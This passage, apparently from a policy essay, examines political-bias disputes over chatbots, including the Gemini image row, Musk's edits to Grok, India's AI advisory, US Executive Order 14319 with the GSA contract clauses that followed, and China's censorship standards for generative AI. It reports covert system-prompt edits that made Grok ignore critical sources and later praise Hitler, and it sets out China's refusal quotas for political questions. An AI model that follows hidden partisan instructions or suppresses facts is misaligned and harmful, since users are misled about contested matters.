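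Other critics claimed far more than the pictures could support. According to *Sundar Pichai blasts Google staff for offending customers with Gemini AI bias* (Hetzner, 2024), Musk presented the pictures as vindicating believers in the "Great Replacement", a conspiracy theory that elites are deliberately replacing white populations. The pictures came from a clumsy rewriting rule, which is not evidence for that theory.

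The complaints also continued after the pause. In June, more than three months later, Vance and two other senators wrote to Pichai about Gemini's "woke ideology". They asked how Google had developed the model and what it was doing to prevent political bias, according to *Lummis, Lee and Vance Demand Answers from Google Over Woke Gemini AI* (2024), published by Senator Cynthia Lummis's office. Those questions were relevant to the complaint, and Google had answered them only in outline. Vance, by then vice president, raised the subject again at a Paris summit in February 2025, according to The New York Sun's *After a Campaign Against DEI, Trump Administration and Allies Turn Their Attention*. That July, the White House used the pictures as an example in its executive order.

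### What Musk did with his own chatbot

Musk praised the pursuit of truth "without regard to criticism" in the post promoting Grok, but Grok soon also gave answers he disliked. The Australian Academy of the Humanities noted that it had turned out no less "woke" than its competitors.

In February 2025, users found an instruction in Grok's system prompt to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, said that an employee had added it without approval, and the company removed it. In May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI blamed another unauthorised change and started publishing Grok's system prompts so that outsiders could follow later edits.

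That June, a user asked Grok whether the left or the right had been more violent in the United States since 2016, and Grok answered that right-wing violence had been more frequent and deadly. Musk publicly called this a "major fail" and "objectively false", accused Grok of parroting the traditional media and said he was working on it. Most published counts of political killings supported Grok's answer, at least on deaths. In early July, xAI instructed Grok to treat subjective viewpoints from the media as biased and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if they were well substantiated. Two days later, Grok was praising Hitler on X. xAI deleted the line about political incorrectness and apologised, blaming a separate code change for leading Grok to echo extremist posts.

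Musk kept correcting individual answers. On 10 July, Grok named misinformation as the biggest threat to Western civilisation. Musk called the answer idiotic and promised to fix it, and Grok then named low birth rates, one of his long-standing worries. For *How Elon Musk Is Remaking Grok in His Image*, the New York Times (2025) put 41 political questions to successive versions of the chatbot. Between May and 11 July, Grok's answers moved right on more than half of the questions but left on about a third, so Musk's control was far from complete.

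Musk does badly on the reversal test. In 2024 he objected to a company letting its politics shape a chatbot's answers, and in 2025 he changed his own chatbot when its answers conflicted with his politics. He could reply that he was correcting errors in both cases, and he may well believe it. The published instructions did ask for evidence. But he could favour his own side without changing his principle, because he decided which answers were errors, and the errors that provoked him most helped his opponents. This looks more like motivated reasoning than pretext. xAI also deserves some credit for publishing the prompts, since critics could otherwise have proved much less. Musk's motive doesn't settle how Grok behaves, and Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, did well on Anthropic's paired prompts.

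### The Indian government and the answer about Modi

In the same week as the American row, an Indian user posted Gemini's answer to whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist. The answer was that he had been accused of policies some experts characterised as fascist. The same question about Donald Trump produced a suggestion to search Google, and the answer about Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, was much more guarded. Rajeev Chandrasekhar, the junior minister for information technology, said on 23 February that the answer about Modi broke India's internet rules and several provisions of its criminal law. Google replied that it had worked quickly to address the issue and that Gemini might be unreliable on political topics.

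The complaint had some merit, because Gemini had treated three politicians differently. But the senator pictures were false, while some experts had in fact described Modi's policies that way. Chandrasekhar's legal accusation also didn't match the unequal treatment. Google could have removed the inconsistency by making Gemini equally blunt about Trump and Zelensky, without changing the answer he called illegal. To pass the reversal test, he would have had to threaten Google over an equally harsh answer about one of Modi's opponents, but his public case was about Modi.

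On 1 March his ministry issued an advisory that went much further. It told platforms to get the government's explicit permission before offering "under-tested" or unreliable AI models to Indian users, and to ensure that their models did not permit bias or threaten the integrity of elections. The next day Modi's party named Chandrasekhar as a candidate for parliament, with voting due to begin on 19 April. Indian entrepreneurs and foreign investors protested that the permission rule would crush small companies, and on 4 March Chandrasekhar said it did not apply to start-ups.

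The ministry replaced the advisory on 15 March. The new version dropped the need for permission but kept the language on bias and elections, along with a requirement to label unreliable output. A government determined to vet every chatbot before the election would probably have kept the permission rule, so dropping it is evidence against that motive. Haste explains the first version at least as well. The new version still let officials decide what counted as bias, weeks before an election in which their own party was standing.

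Google had begun to block Gemini from answering questions about the Indian election. It had announced such limits in December, before the question about Modi, so the minister can't have been the only reason for them. The limits could still help incumbents, since Gemini couldn't repeat criticism of them when it refused to discuss the election.

### What a case record can show about motive

Public records show that Musk complained about "woke" AI before xAI existed, and that Jordan's investigation began before Gemini generated the images. They also show what people did once political neutrality no longer suited them, which is more informative than their earlier statements supporting it. In Torba's case, the chatbots he offered conflicted with that principle from the start.

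The records can't show whether Musk privately thought Grok might be right about political violence. An internal message in which he conceded this but ordered the change anyway would be strong evidence of pretext. Without one, his public remarks are equally consistent with an honest mistake. The record also leaves out people who noticed a slant that helped them and kept quiet, because such silence is rarely reported. That makes it easier to catch a party being inconsistent than to find one that passed up an advantage.

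## The United States order on ideological neutrality

President Trump signed Executive Order 14319 on 23 July 2025, seventeen months after Google paused Gemini's generation of pictures of people. The order turned the complaint about those pictures into federal purchasing policy. Over the next fourteen months, officials turned the order into a budget-office memo and then into three successive versions of a contract clause. The wording on neutrality changed each time, and the changes are useful evidence about motive because they show what officials kept and what they gave up once companies objected.

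### What the order requires

The order's statement of purpose criticizes "ideological biases or social agendas" in AI models and singles out one ideology, DEI. Under the order, DEI in AI includes suppressing or distorting facts about race or sex, manipulating how a model represents races and sexes, and discriminating by race or sex. It also includes the "incorporation" of concepts such as critical race theory, transgenderism, unconscious bias, intersectionality and systemic racism.

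People of any politics could object to a chatbot that hides facts about race, but incorporating a concept is a much vaguer offence. Suppose an official in the housing department asks a chatbot why fewer black Americans than white Americans own their homes. An answer that mentions decades of discriminatory lending would be historically accurate, but a critic could say that it incorporates the concept of systemic racism. The order defines terms such as "agency" and "LLM" but not "ideological", "partisan" or "neutral", so an agency would have to decide for itself whether the answer was neutral.

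The order gives three examples without naming the models. The first is recognisably Gemini, which produced pictures of popes, Vikings and Founding Fathers of the wrong race or sex. In the second, a model refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but made them for other races. In the third, a model told a user not to "misgender" anyone, even to stop a nuclear apocalypse. A single rule against "bias" would have to cover three different kinds of fault. Gemini got facts wrong, the second model treated matching requests unequally, and the third made a moral judgement that many people would find absurd.

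The rule has two parts. The truth-seeking principle requires models to answer factual questions truthfully, put historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity first, and admit uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The ideological neutrality principle requires them to be nonpartisan tools that do not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI". Developers also must not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgements unless the user prompts those judgements or can readily see them.

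The ban on encoding judgements applies only when a vendor does so "intentionally", so a model that unintentionally picked up a political lean from web text would not break it. That model might still break the broader requirement to be neutral, which applies regardless of intent. The ban also has an exception for visible judgements. Section 4 describes the second principle as a requirement "to be transparent about ideological judgments" and lets vendors meet it by disclosing the system prompt, specifications, evaluations or similar documents. On that reading, a vendor could sell the government an openly opinionated chatbot as long as it published the instructions that made it so. The disclosure option doesn't extend to truth-seeking, so publishing an instruction to falsify history would not excuse the vendor.

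Agencies must write both principles into new contracts for LLMs and, where practicable, into existing ones. If a vendor breaks the terms and does not fix the problem within a reasonable period, the agency can end the contract and charge the vendor the cost of decommissioning the model. The order sets no upper limit on this charge.

The order applies only to what the government buys. The White House wrote that the federal government should be "hesitant to regulate" AI models in the private marketplace. Developers that don't sell to agencies can ignore the order, while those that do can either adjust their main model for everyone or maintain a separate configuration for the government. The order also gives nobody a right to enforce it against the government in court, so a citizen who thought an agency had bought a chatbot biased towards Republicans could not use the order to make the agency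 drop it.

### What the budget office asks of vendors

The order gave the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agency spending, 120 days to write guidance. OMB's director, Russell Vought, signed memo M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, on 11 December 2025, three weeks late. The memo applies the principles to every LLM that an agency buys, whatever the intended use (Vought, 2025). Vought exempted national security systems but encouraged their managers to follow the guidance anyway. Models that agencies obtain under a free open-source licence are also exempt, although agencies should check them first.

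Every vendor has to provide four things:

- an acceptable use policy, which sets out what customers may and may not do with the model;
- a model, system or data card, which summarises training, known risks and test results;
- resources for users, such as tutorials;
- a way for users to report answers that violate the principles.

A large developer would have most of this on its website already, and a general email inbox is enough for the last item.

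An agency that wants more assurance, for instance because the public will use the chatbot, can ask for a second set of documents. These documents describe what the developer did in training that affects factual accuracy, what the system prompt tells the model to do when evidence is contradictory or open to interpretation, and what kinds of output the filters block. The agency can also ask whether anyone trained the model abroad or changed it to comply with the rules of any government other than the US federal government. That would cover Chinese content rules, European regulation and apparently the laws of American states.

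Bias tests belong to this second set. An agency may ask for the results and methods of any bias evaluations the vendor has run, and Vought gives paired prompts on political topics as an example. He didn't specify the topics, the scoring method or a passing score, or require an independent tester, so a vendor can design the test, run it on its own product and report the result. Anthropic had published this kind of evaluation a month earlier.

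The memo leaves much to agencies' judgment. Vought noted that truth-seeking probably matters more than ideological neutrality for a tool that summarises cybersecurity incidents. He told agencies to avoid asking for model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and recognised that a reseller may know much less about a model than its developer. He also told agencies to make the important requirements conditions of eligibility and payment, so that they could end a contract if a vendor refused to correct a violation.

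Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies and set up a way for employees to report biased answers. The order has no expiry date, but the memo expires after two years, on 11 December 2027, unless OMB's director decides otherwise.

### Five versions of the neutrality rule

Vought presented the two principles as the order's own, but he left out the words "such as DEI" after "ideological dogmas" without giving a reason. His memo does not mention DEI at all.

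The reference to diversity, equity and inclusion returned three months later, on 6 March 2026, in a draft clause from the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that other agencies buy through. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) prohibited manipulation in favour of "ideological dogmas such as Diversity, Equity, Inclusion". The rest of the sentence follows the order almost word for word, so GSA's drafters may have copied the phrase from the order without deciding to reverse Vought's change.

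The March draft went further than the order. It covered AI systems in general, not only LLMs. It kept the ban on intentionally encoding ideological judgements but dropped the exception for judgements that users prompt or can readily see, so a vendor could no longer rely on disclosure alone. The government could run automated tests at any time, using its own benchmarks, for "bias, truthfulness, safety, unsolicited ideological content" and any other factor it chose. It did not have to reveal the questions or the method. If it disliked the results, it could suspend the system until the vendor dealt with the problem. The draft made vendors liable for decommissioning costs without mentioning the order's period for correcting problems. It was more lenient in requiring contractors only to make "commercial efforts" to ensure compliance.

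GSA published a second draft on 17 June and invited comments until 3 August, according to its *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026). GSA had again removed the mention of DEI, but it kept the duty of neutrality and made it stricter in places. The law firm Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026) quoted a passage that now listed the methods contractors must not use to embed ideological judgements. The list covers nearly every point at which a developer can shape a chatbot's politics, including the selection of training data, fine-tuning, system prompts and retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents before it answers.

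The June draft spelled out violations in more detail, but it also protected vendors better. The law firm Crowell & Moring explains in *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) that the draft covered only LLMs, capped what vendors could owe for decommissioning, and required GSA to give written notice and time to fix a fault before ending a contract for cause.

On 28 September GSA issued the clause and dropped most of the neutrality language, including the ban on partisan or ideological judgements. Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) compared the June and September versions and found that a single obligation had replaced the whole framework. Contractors must now use "reasonable efforts" to design, train and configure a model to answer factual questions and to prioritise "accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity".

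The policy GSA issued kept some of the March draft. FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* quoted the government's right to test models for "unsolicited ideological content" and to suspend a model "at any time". The June draft had allowed suspension only until the vendor fixed the problem. Contractors must report any change that materially increases bias in a model's output within seven days. If GSA ends a contract for cause, the vendor now owes at most 25% of the affected order's value in decommissioning costs.

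| Date | Text | Names DEI? | Duty on political content |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Executive order | Yes | Be neutral; encode no ideological judgements unless the user prompts them or can see them |
| December 2025 | OMB memo | No | The same |
| March 2026 | First GSA draft | Yes | Make commercial efforts to be neutral; no exception for visible judgements |
| June 2026 | Second GSA draft | No | Be neutral; embed no ideological judgements by a list of named methods |
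| September 2026 | GSA clause | No | Make reasonable efforts at accuracy and objectivity |

The clause took effect on 19 October 2026. MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* reported that the clause applies to new GSA solicitations and that contracting officers may add it to existing contracts. GSA planned to add it to the Multiple Award Schedule, its standing set of contracts for commercial products, on 6 November, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. The clause is currently a "class deviation", an official departure from GSA's own regulation. A formal rulemaking with another round of public comments will follow, so the wording may change again.

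None of this repeals the order. Agencies must still buy only models built in accordance with the two principles, and must write that requirement into their contracts. The September clause still requires a contractor to supply documents and testing methods related to the "unbiased AI principles" on request, although it no longer lists those principles, according to FedScoop's *‘Hallelujah’*. An agency that buys through GSA could meet the order by adding its own neutrality terms, or it could decide that "reasonable efforts" at objectivity are enough, so two agencies could hold the same chatbot to different standards.

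### What drove the changes

Industry complaints explain much of the revision, but the evidence is stronger for some changes than for others. Companies heavily opposed the March draft, and much of their opposition concerned matters unrelated to politics, such as a ban on AI components from outside the United States and the government's broad rights to use the systems. Some complaints also concerned neutrality. Mondaq's *AI For Government* (2026) warned contractors in March that the requirements for "unbiased" AI were ambiguous. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Terms for AI* (2026) listed the neutrality principles and the government's testing rights among its members' concerns and argued that unnecessary burdens could drive companies out of the federal market.

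Neither of those objections was specifically about DEI, so removing the word did little to answer them. It also made the rule more ambiguous, because DEI was its only example. When GSA sought views on the June draft, it asked five questions about scope, data ownership, responsibilities, subcontracting and foreign control, but did not ask whether the neutrality duty was workable.

Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, counted more than 75 comments by the August deadline. The coalition, whose members sell commercial products and services to the government, wrote that contractors who merely supply or operate another company's model "cannot as a general matter guarantee model neutrality". This is a strong practical point, because a reseller doesn't choose the training data or write the base system prompt, but the June draft would have made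 it responsible for both. Palantir, which sells data-analysis software that runs on other companies' models, called on GSA to withdraw the rule entirely, arguing among other things that the clause contradicted the Trump administration's own priorities.

Civil-liberties groups objected on different grounds. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), the Electronic Privacy Information Center, Upturn and the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) sent a joint letter that named the neutrality principles as one of their main concerns. This was the reverse of Yandle's coalition, since companies that wanted lower costs and activists who feared political control both asked GSA to remove the same passage. GSA removed most of it.

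After GSA issued the clause, Jessica Tillipman, a government procurement law specialist at George Washington University, greeted the change with "Hallelujah". She said it reflected how unworkable the requirement was "both technically and contractually", while the order limited how far GSA could go. GSA's spokesperson similarly said the agency was responding to comments by reducing duplicate burdens, clarifying definitions and making the clause more practical for commercial companies. Neither suggested that GSA had decided neutrality was a bad aim.

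The timing raises a small doubt about this account. ExecutiveGov's *GSA Memo Sets Data Safeguarding Rules for Contractor LLMs* (2026) reported that GSA's memo dates approval of the LLM section to July, before the comment period closed. If GSA had settled the text by then, the August comments can't have changed it. But the July approval may have covered an earlier text, or only the decision to proceed by deviation. Some changes look like responses to the public. For example, GSA's new definition of sensitive usage information closely resembles a test Tillipman proposed at the agency's July listening session. GSA said it did not expect to publish a line-by-line account of its changes, so outsiders can't match each deletion to a cause.

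The government was still concerned with DEI when it dropped the subject from the AI clause. On 26 March 2026, between the two drafts, Trump signed a separate order saying that agencies should not do business with contractors that engage in racially discriminatory DEI activities, and GSA changed its purchasing rules to carry it out. GSA may have thought that the AI clause no longer needed to mention DEI, but that is only a guess.

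### Authors and likely beneficiaries

Trump signed the order, Vought signed the memo, and GSA's senior procurement executive, Jeffrey Koses, signed the memo that contains the September clause. The signers took responsibility for these texts but did not necessarily draft them, and the order does not list the staff or outside advisers who worked on it. The White House's AI czar, David Sacks, later accused Anthropic of liberal bias, which shows that he shared the complaint in the order but not that he wrote it.

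A coalition with different motives may have produced the order. For example, an adviser who had opposed DEI for years, a strategist who wanted a popular phrase before the next election and a procurement lawyer who wanted enforceable terms could all have contributed. The preamble reads like the work of a campaigner, while Section 4, with its instructions to account for technical limitations and "avoid over-prescription", reads more like that of someone who expected to deal with vendors. This is only an impression from the prose, but it is a reason not to assign a single motive to the whole text.

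The rules could benefit some developers commercially. The disclosure option adds little work for a developer that already publishes its instructions, as xAI had done with Grok's system prompts since May 2025. The memo's bias tests suit a developer with a paired-prompt evaluation ready, such as Anthropic. Both companies could therefore gain, even though Sacks regarded one of them as an offender. The March draft would have helped American developers by excluding foreign competitors, but GSA dropped the ban in June. Resellers and platform companies stood to lose because they would have had to answer for models they did not control.

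A developer with a reputation for being less "woke" could gain much more if agencies dropped its rivals. Musk had spent over a year promoting Grok on that basis. But a company's opportunity to profit doesn't show that it influenced the order, and the businesses that commented publicly on GSA's drafts mostly asked for weaker requirements. Those comments don't rule out such influence, because a company that hoped to profit from strict enforcement would have had good reason to keep quiet, like Yandle's bootleggers.

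### The order as conviction

Defenders of the order can point to a real problem. Google had admitted that Gemini invented history, and an agency that relies on a chatbot for research has good reason not to buy one that does this. The government is also a customer and may insist on a product that suits it, which interferes much less with free speech than telling developers what they may sell to the public.

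The administration opposed DEI before chatbots became a political issue. *DEI Implementation* (Styles, 2025) records that on 18 February 2025, five months before the AI order, GSA stopped considering DEI factors when choosing suppliers. The AI order also builds on an order on trustworthy AI in government that Trump signed in December 2020. Politicians who apply the same belief to hiring, contracts and software seem more sincere than those who raise it only where it benefits them politically. But this record is also consistent with partisan strategy, because a party that benefits from opposing DEI in one field will usually benefit from opposing it in others.

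The memo's light requirements are better evidence, and they are consistent with a government that mostly wants to know what it is buying. Vendors can submit existing documents, write their own bias tests and keep their model weights to themselves. The memo also allows ideological judgements that the vendor discloses. Officials who wanted obedient chatbots would have had little reason to make these concessions, especially the last.

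The vague wording also carries a risk for the people who wrote it. A future Democratic president could keep the order and interpret "ideological dogmas" to mean conservative ones. A president can revoke an executive order, so this risk would last only if a successor saw some use for it. Republicans who thought of neutrality purely as a weapon should have worried that Democrats could use it too, but people in power often fail to plan for losing it.

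In September 2026, GSA gave up an explicit ban on partisan judgements, although the order still supported one. Accepting a loss is one of the better signs of sincerity, and the administration lost a tool it could have used against companies it disliked. The evidence would be stronger if GSA had volunteered the change, but companies had warned that they might do their government business outside GSA's contracts, which gave the agency its own reason to back down. It is also unclear whether the White House asked for the change or welcomed it.

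### The order as advantage

Critics can point first to the ideas the order names. Its title refers to preventing "woke" AI, its definition lists five concepts that the American left uses and the right tends to reject, and all three examples involve offences against conservative opinion. An even-handed drafter could easily have found an example from the other side. The order doesn't mention Grok's instruction to ignore sources critical of Musk and Trump, which had come to light five months earlier, though it is hard to think of a clearer case of somebody encoding a partisan judgement in a chatbot.

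Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable* rejects the wider campaign's demands to embed conservative values "guised as neutrality", as well as the idea of building rival, less "woke" systems. The charge that neutrality is a guise for conservative values fits the order's preamble well but its second principle less well, since a model that secretly promoted conservative positions would break that principle just as one that secretly promoted DEI would.

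The order's effect depends heavily on who applies it, and in each version the government does. GSA's clause lets officials decide what counts as ideological, write the test and suspend the model. Corynne McSherry, EFF's legal director, accepted that the government should test models for bias but said she did not know what "unsolicited ideological content" meant. She worried that officials could use the phrase to label a view "ideological" and refuse to work with a company on that basis. Quinn Anex-Ries, a policy analyst at CDT, thought the September version gave less opportunity for "political weaponization" than the drafts, but said an administration with a political agenda could still interpret the remaining language broadly to pressure a vendor.

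The order may influence chatbots' answers even if officials never enforce it. A vendor that cannot see the benchmark will try to guess what officials object to, and the order contains a list. The vendor can protect its contract by training its chatbot to be cautious about systemic racism or gender identity, even where a truthful answer would mention them. The order has no similar list of conservative ideas. The light paperwork, which defenders cite as a sign of good faith, does not prevent this because the vendor still doesn't know how officials will judge its chatbot's answers.

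The order's defenders can fairly answer part of this criticism. Most of the prominent complaints about chatbot politics by July 2025 came from conservatives, so the one-sided examples may simply reflect the complaints its drafters had heard. This answer is less convincing because Grok's misconduct was well known and the order presents its examples as products of DEI rather than as instances of a general fault.

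### The wording and the remedy

Naming DEI made little legal difference. In the phrase "ideological dogmas such as DEI", DEI is only an example, so the ban has the same scope without it. The main effect of naming it is to draw vendors' and officials' attention to DEI. When Vought and GSA removed it, they made the text more even-handed while giving up almost none of the government's powers. The June deletion is therefore weak evidence that their views had changed, especially as GSA tightened the neutrality duty in the same draft. The September deletion is stronger evidence because it removed an actual obligation.

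The wording test counts against the order, but much less against the memo, whose text would suit a party on either side. The memo came from the same White House five months later, so its neutral language could mean that officials cared about the principle or had learned to express it more carefully. The test can't distinguish between those explanations, for the same reason it can't detect a skilled opportunist.

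The order's remedies are better than many critics allow. A requirement to be truthful addresses the complaint that Gemini falsified history. Paired prompts, which Vought suggested for political topics, can also detect a model that celebrates one race's achievements but refuses to celebrate another's. A test for "unsolicited" ideological content fits Gemini's fault quite precisely, because Gemini added "diverse" to requests from users who hadn't asked for diversity.

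The order's rules don't match its examples in several places. Two of the three examples concern pictures, but the order binds agencies only when they buy LLMs, which it defines as models that produce natural language. Vought's memo extends the documentation requirements to image generators "where practicable". A drafter worried mainly about false pictures would probably have covered image models from the start, although a language model did rewrite Gemini's requests. False pictures also cannot justify treating the mere incorporation of a concept such as unconscious bias as a violation. Researchers disagree about how well the concept holds up, and a truthful chatbot would have to say so.

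GSA's March draft went too far in another direction by prohibiting an AI system from refusing a government request on the basis of the vendor's discretionary policies. This would have addressed refusals like the one in the order's second example, but it would also have applied to a vendor's policy against, for example, helping with surveillance. A rule that broad gives the government control over the vendor in matters unrelated to political neutrality.

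Even an honest tester has a reason to keep benchmark questions secret before a test, because developers could train their models to pass those questions and nothing else. After the test, GSA could publish the old questions with the scores and use new ones next time, which would let outsiders check whether it penalised left-wing and right-wing slant equally. The March draft instead classed the benchmarks and methods as government data, with no duty to release them at any stage. Officials who intended to apply the rule evenly would have lost very little by agreeing to publish them afterwards.

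## China's core socialist values requirement

The Chinese government can keep a chatbot from the public, a stronger power than an American agency's ability to decline to buy one. Its Interim Measures, which took effect on 15 August 2023, apply to anyone who offers generative AI to the public in mainland China. They exempt universities, companies and research institutes that build or use a model without opening it to the public. These rules wouldn't stop a laboratory from training a model that argues for multiparty elections, as long as the public can't use it. The exemption suggests that officials were more concerned with who would read a model's output than with what it could write.

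### What Article 4 requires

Article 4 opens with the political demand to uphold the core socialist values. It bans incitement to overthrow the socialist system and content that harms the nation's image, as well as false information and content that undermines social stability or promotes terrorism, ethnic hatred or obscenity.

The Communist Party set out the twelve values at its 2012 congress. They are prosperity, democracy, civility and harmony for the country; freedom, equality, justice and the rule of law for society; and patriotism, dedication, integrity and friendship for individuals. The Party decides what these words mean, and it holds that democracy in China works under its leadership. A chatbot that said democracy and freedom require competing parties could therefore break the rule, even though it appeals to two of the twelve values.

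The rest of Article 4 would look familiar to a European or American regulator. Besides the duties on discrimination and accuracy, providers must respect intellectual property, trade secrets, privacy and reputation, and make their services more transparent. A government that wanted only to shield itself from criticism would not need most of these duties, but it would benefit from them because they make the political demand look like one item in an ordinary consumer-protection law.

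Article 9 makes the provider responsible for a chatbot's output as if the provider had produced it. The American order makes an exception for ideological judgements that a user has asked for, but the Chinese rules do not, so a company breaks them even if a user coaxes its chatbot into mocking the Party.

### From filing to penalty

Article 17 imposes extra duties on services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", which in practice means any general-purpose chatbot. The process runs as follows:

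1. The company filters its training data, tests its model and carries out a security assessment.
2. It files its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. "Filing" sounds like a notification, but Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, describe it as government approval that a company needs before release. By the CAC's count, 238 services completed it in 2024.
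3. After release, the company watches for illegal content. When it finds some, it must stop the output, retrain the model and report to the authorities. It must also report users who break the law with its chatbot.
4. Officials may inspect the company at any stage, and it must explain where its training data came from, how its staff labelled the data and how its algorithms work.
5. Officials can issue a warning, criticise the company publicly or order a correction. If it refuses, or the case is serious, they can suspend the service, and they can refer crimes for prosecution.

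Article 20 of the Interim Measures allows China to block foreign chatbots that don't comply. China began blocking ChatGPT in February 2023, five months before it issued the measures.

The CAC also checks chatbots' answers. Pan and Xu cite a Carnegie Endowment account of specialised CAC teams that audited how models handled politically sensitive questions. From April to July 2025 the CAC ran a campaign called "Clear and Bright" against the misuse of AI. It reported afterwards that the developer BaiChuan had stopped using questionable data sources and that companies including 360, a security firm, had improved their filters for politically sensitive and pornographic material. The regulator has reasons to exaggerate its success, but its report is still an official statement that companies adjusted their systems to block political content.

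The Interim Measures refer most violations to other laws, chiefly the Cybersecurity Law. Amendments that took effect on 1 January 2026 raised that law's top fine for failing to deal with prohibited content to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million).

### How the standard turns values into a test

A company must decide what counts as a failure before it can test a model for "patriotism". TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, provided criteria on 29 February 2024 in *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (2024). The State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), a national standard based on that document, came into force on 1 November 2025.

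The content standard is officially a recommendation, but according to its introduction it supports the filing process, so a company that hopes to release a chatbot has good reason to treat it as compulsory. A separate standard for labelling AI-generated content, which took effect two months earlier, is mandatory, according to Tech Jacks Solutions.

The standard lists 31 risks in five groups. Eight involve violating the core socialist values, nine discrimination, five commercial wrongdoing, seven harm to other people's rights, and two inaccurate or useless answers in sensitive services such as medicine. The eight political risks largely repeat the bans in Article 4, and the twelve values are not listed individually. A chatbot can therefore meet the requirement to uphold the values by avoiding these eight risks, without praising socialism.

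| What the company checks | Minimum sample | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Each source of training data | A random sample | Reject the source if over 5% is illegal or "unhealthy" |
| Filtered training data, by hand | 4,000 items of each kind (text, images and so on) | At least 96% acceptable |
| Filtered training data, by software | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |
| Answers to risky questions | 1,000 by hand and 1,000 by software, from a bank of 2,000 | At least 90% show none of the 31 risks |
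| Questions the model must refuse | 300, from a bank of 500 | Refuse at least 95% |
| Questions the model must not refuse | 300, from a bank of 500 | Refuse at most 5% |

Companies write the questions themselves, much as American vendors may design their own bias tests, and must update their question banks at least monthly. They must also keep a list of at least 10,000 keywords and update it at least weekly, so they can quickly add a name or event that has just become sensitive. The list must include at least 200 keywords for each political risk but only 100 for each kind of discrimination.

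A model can pass the 90% threshold even if a hundred of a thousand test answers contain a listed risk, which is looser than China's reputation for censorship might suggest. However, the test covers the model's raw output, and companies add filters afterwards. They must also tell users that repeated illegal inputs can lead to suspension.

Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek helped draft the standard, alongside a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. Large developers can afford question banks and monitoring staff more easily than small ones, so some of the drafters may profit from the requirements they helped write. The standard contains no evidence that they sought this advantage.

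### A question to refuse and a question to answer

The standard doesn't publish test questions, so this example is invented. Suppose a user types, "Write a leaflet calling on workers to overthrow the socialist system." Incitement to overthrow the system is the first risk the standard lists, so the company puts the request in its bank of questions to refuse. When the company tests the model on 300 questions from that bank, the model must refuse at least 285.

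A user might ask, "How does the National People's Congress choose China's president?" The standard requires a model to be willing to discuss China's political system, along with the country's beliefs, image, culture, customs, ethnic groups, geography, history and "heroic martyrs". The model may refuse no more than 15 out of 300 questions on these topics, so apologizing and changing the subject would count against the company.

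The model must also answer without producing content that falls under any of the 31 risks. It can safely say that the Congress elects the president. A fuller answer would add that Party leaders settle the choice beforehand and that delegates re-elected Xi Jinping in 2023 by 2,952 votes to none. Those facts are accurate, but a cautious developer might fear that officials would see them as harming the nation's image. The easiest way to pass both tests is to describe only the constitutional procedure.

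Some questions could go in either bank. A model must discuss China's history, which includes the killing of protesters around Tiananmen Square in 1989, but that is also one of the subjects that Chinese censors suppress most thoroughly. Companies have a strong incentive to refuse such questions, because an unnecessary refusal uses up only a little of the 5% allowance, while a frank answer might lead to an inspection.

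The limit on refusals suggests that the government hopes to persuade as well as suppress, because it wants chatbots to talk about China's system and its martyrs. If it feared only criticism, it could let them stay silent about politics. A commercial explanation is also possible, since a chatbot that won't discuss its own country is a poor product, and Article 3 of the Interim Measures gives development and security equal weight.

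### What the Party gains and what its leaders say they believe

The Party gains protection from embarrassing facts and from people who might use a chatbot to organise against it. A product that many users consider impartial also repeats the Party's account of events, at the companies' expense. Pan and Xu point out that chatbots hide censorship better than older methods do. A user who finds a web page missing knows that something has been removed, but may not realise this after getting a polite apology or a confident falsehood from a chatbot. People asking about a banned subject for the first time lose the most, since those who already know about it lose little.

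Chinese developers gain as well, because blocking ChatGPT removed their strongest foreign competitor. They are in the position of Yandle's bootleggers, whether or not they lobbied for the block.

The stated aims of the Interim Measures are national security, the public interest, citizens' rights and the healthy development of AI. The leadership's underlying argument is about ideological security, the idea that a state can collapse because its people, and especially its officials, stop believing in it. Xi told officials in December 2012 that the Soviet Communist Party fell partly because its ideals and convictions had wavered. In April 2013 the Party's central office circulated a confidential paper, Document No. 9, warning officials against Western constitutional democracy, "universal values", civil society and the Western idea of a free press, and accusing hostile foreign forces of using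 such ideas to weaken the Party's rule.

Both the speech and the circular were meant for insiders and became public through leaks. Senior officials who saw ideology as a cover story would have had less reason to keep it up in private, so the documents are evidence against pretext. That evidence isn't conclusive, because ambitious officials also perform loyalty for one another. The documents also openly treat the survival of Party rule as the goal, so they don't show disinterested concern for the public. A Chinese court later convicted the journalist Gao Yu of leaking Document No. 9, and she is one of the people Pan and Xu asked chatbots about.

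The Party's leading theorist, Wang Huning, held similar views before he had power. In a 1988 essay, written as an academic in Shanghai, he complained that Communist China had attacked its older values without building core values of its own. After six months in the United States, he published *America Against America* (1991), which described a rich society that individualism was pulling apart. He did not join the Party's central policy office until 1995. The timing suggests that he believed what he wrote, although a young academic in a one-party state also had career reasons to raise concerns the Party would approve of.

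### Belief, control or both

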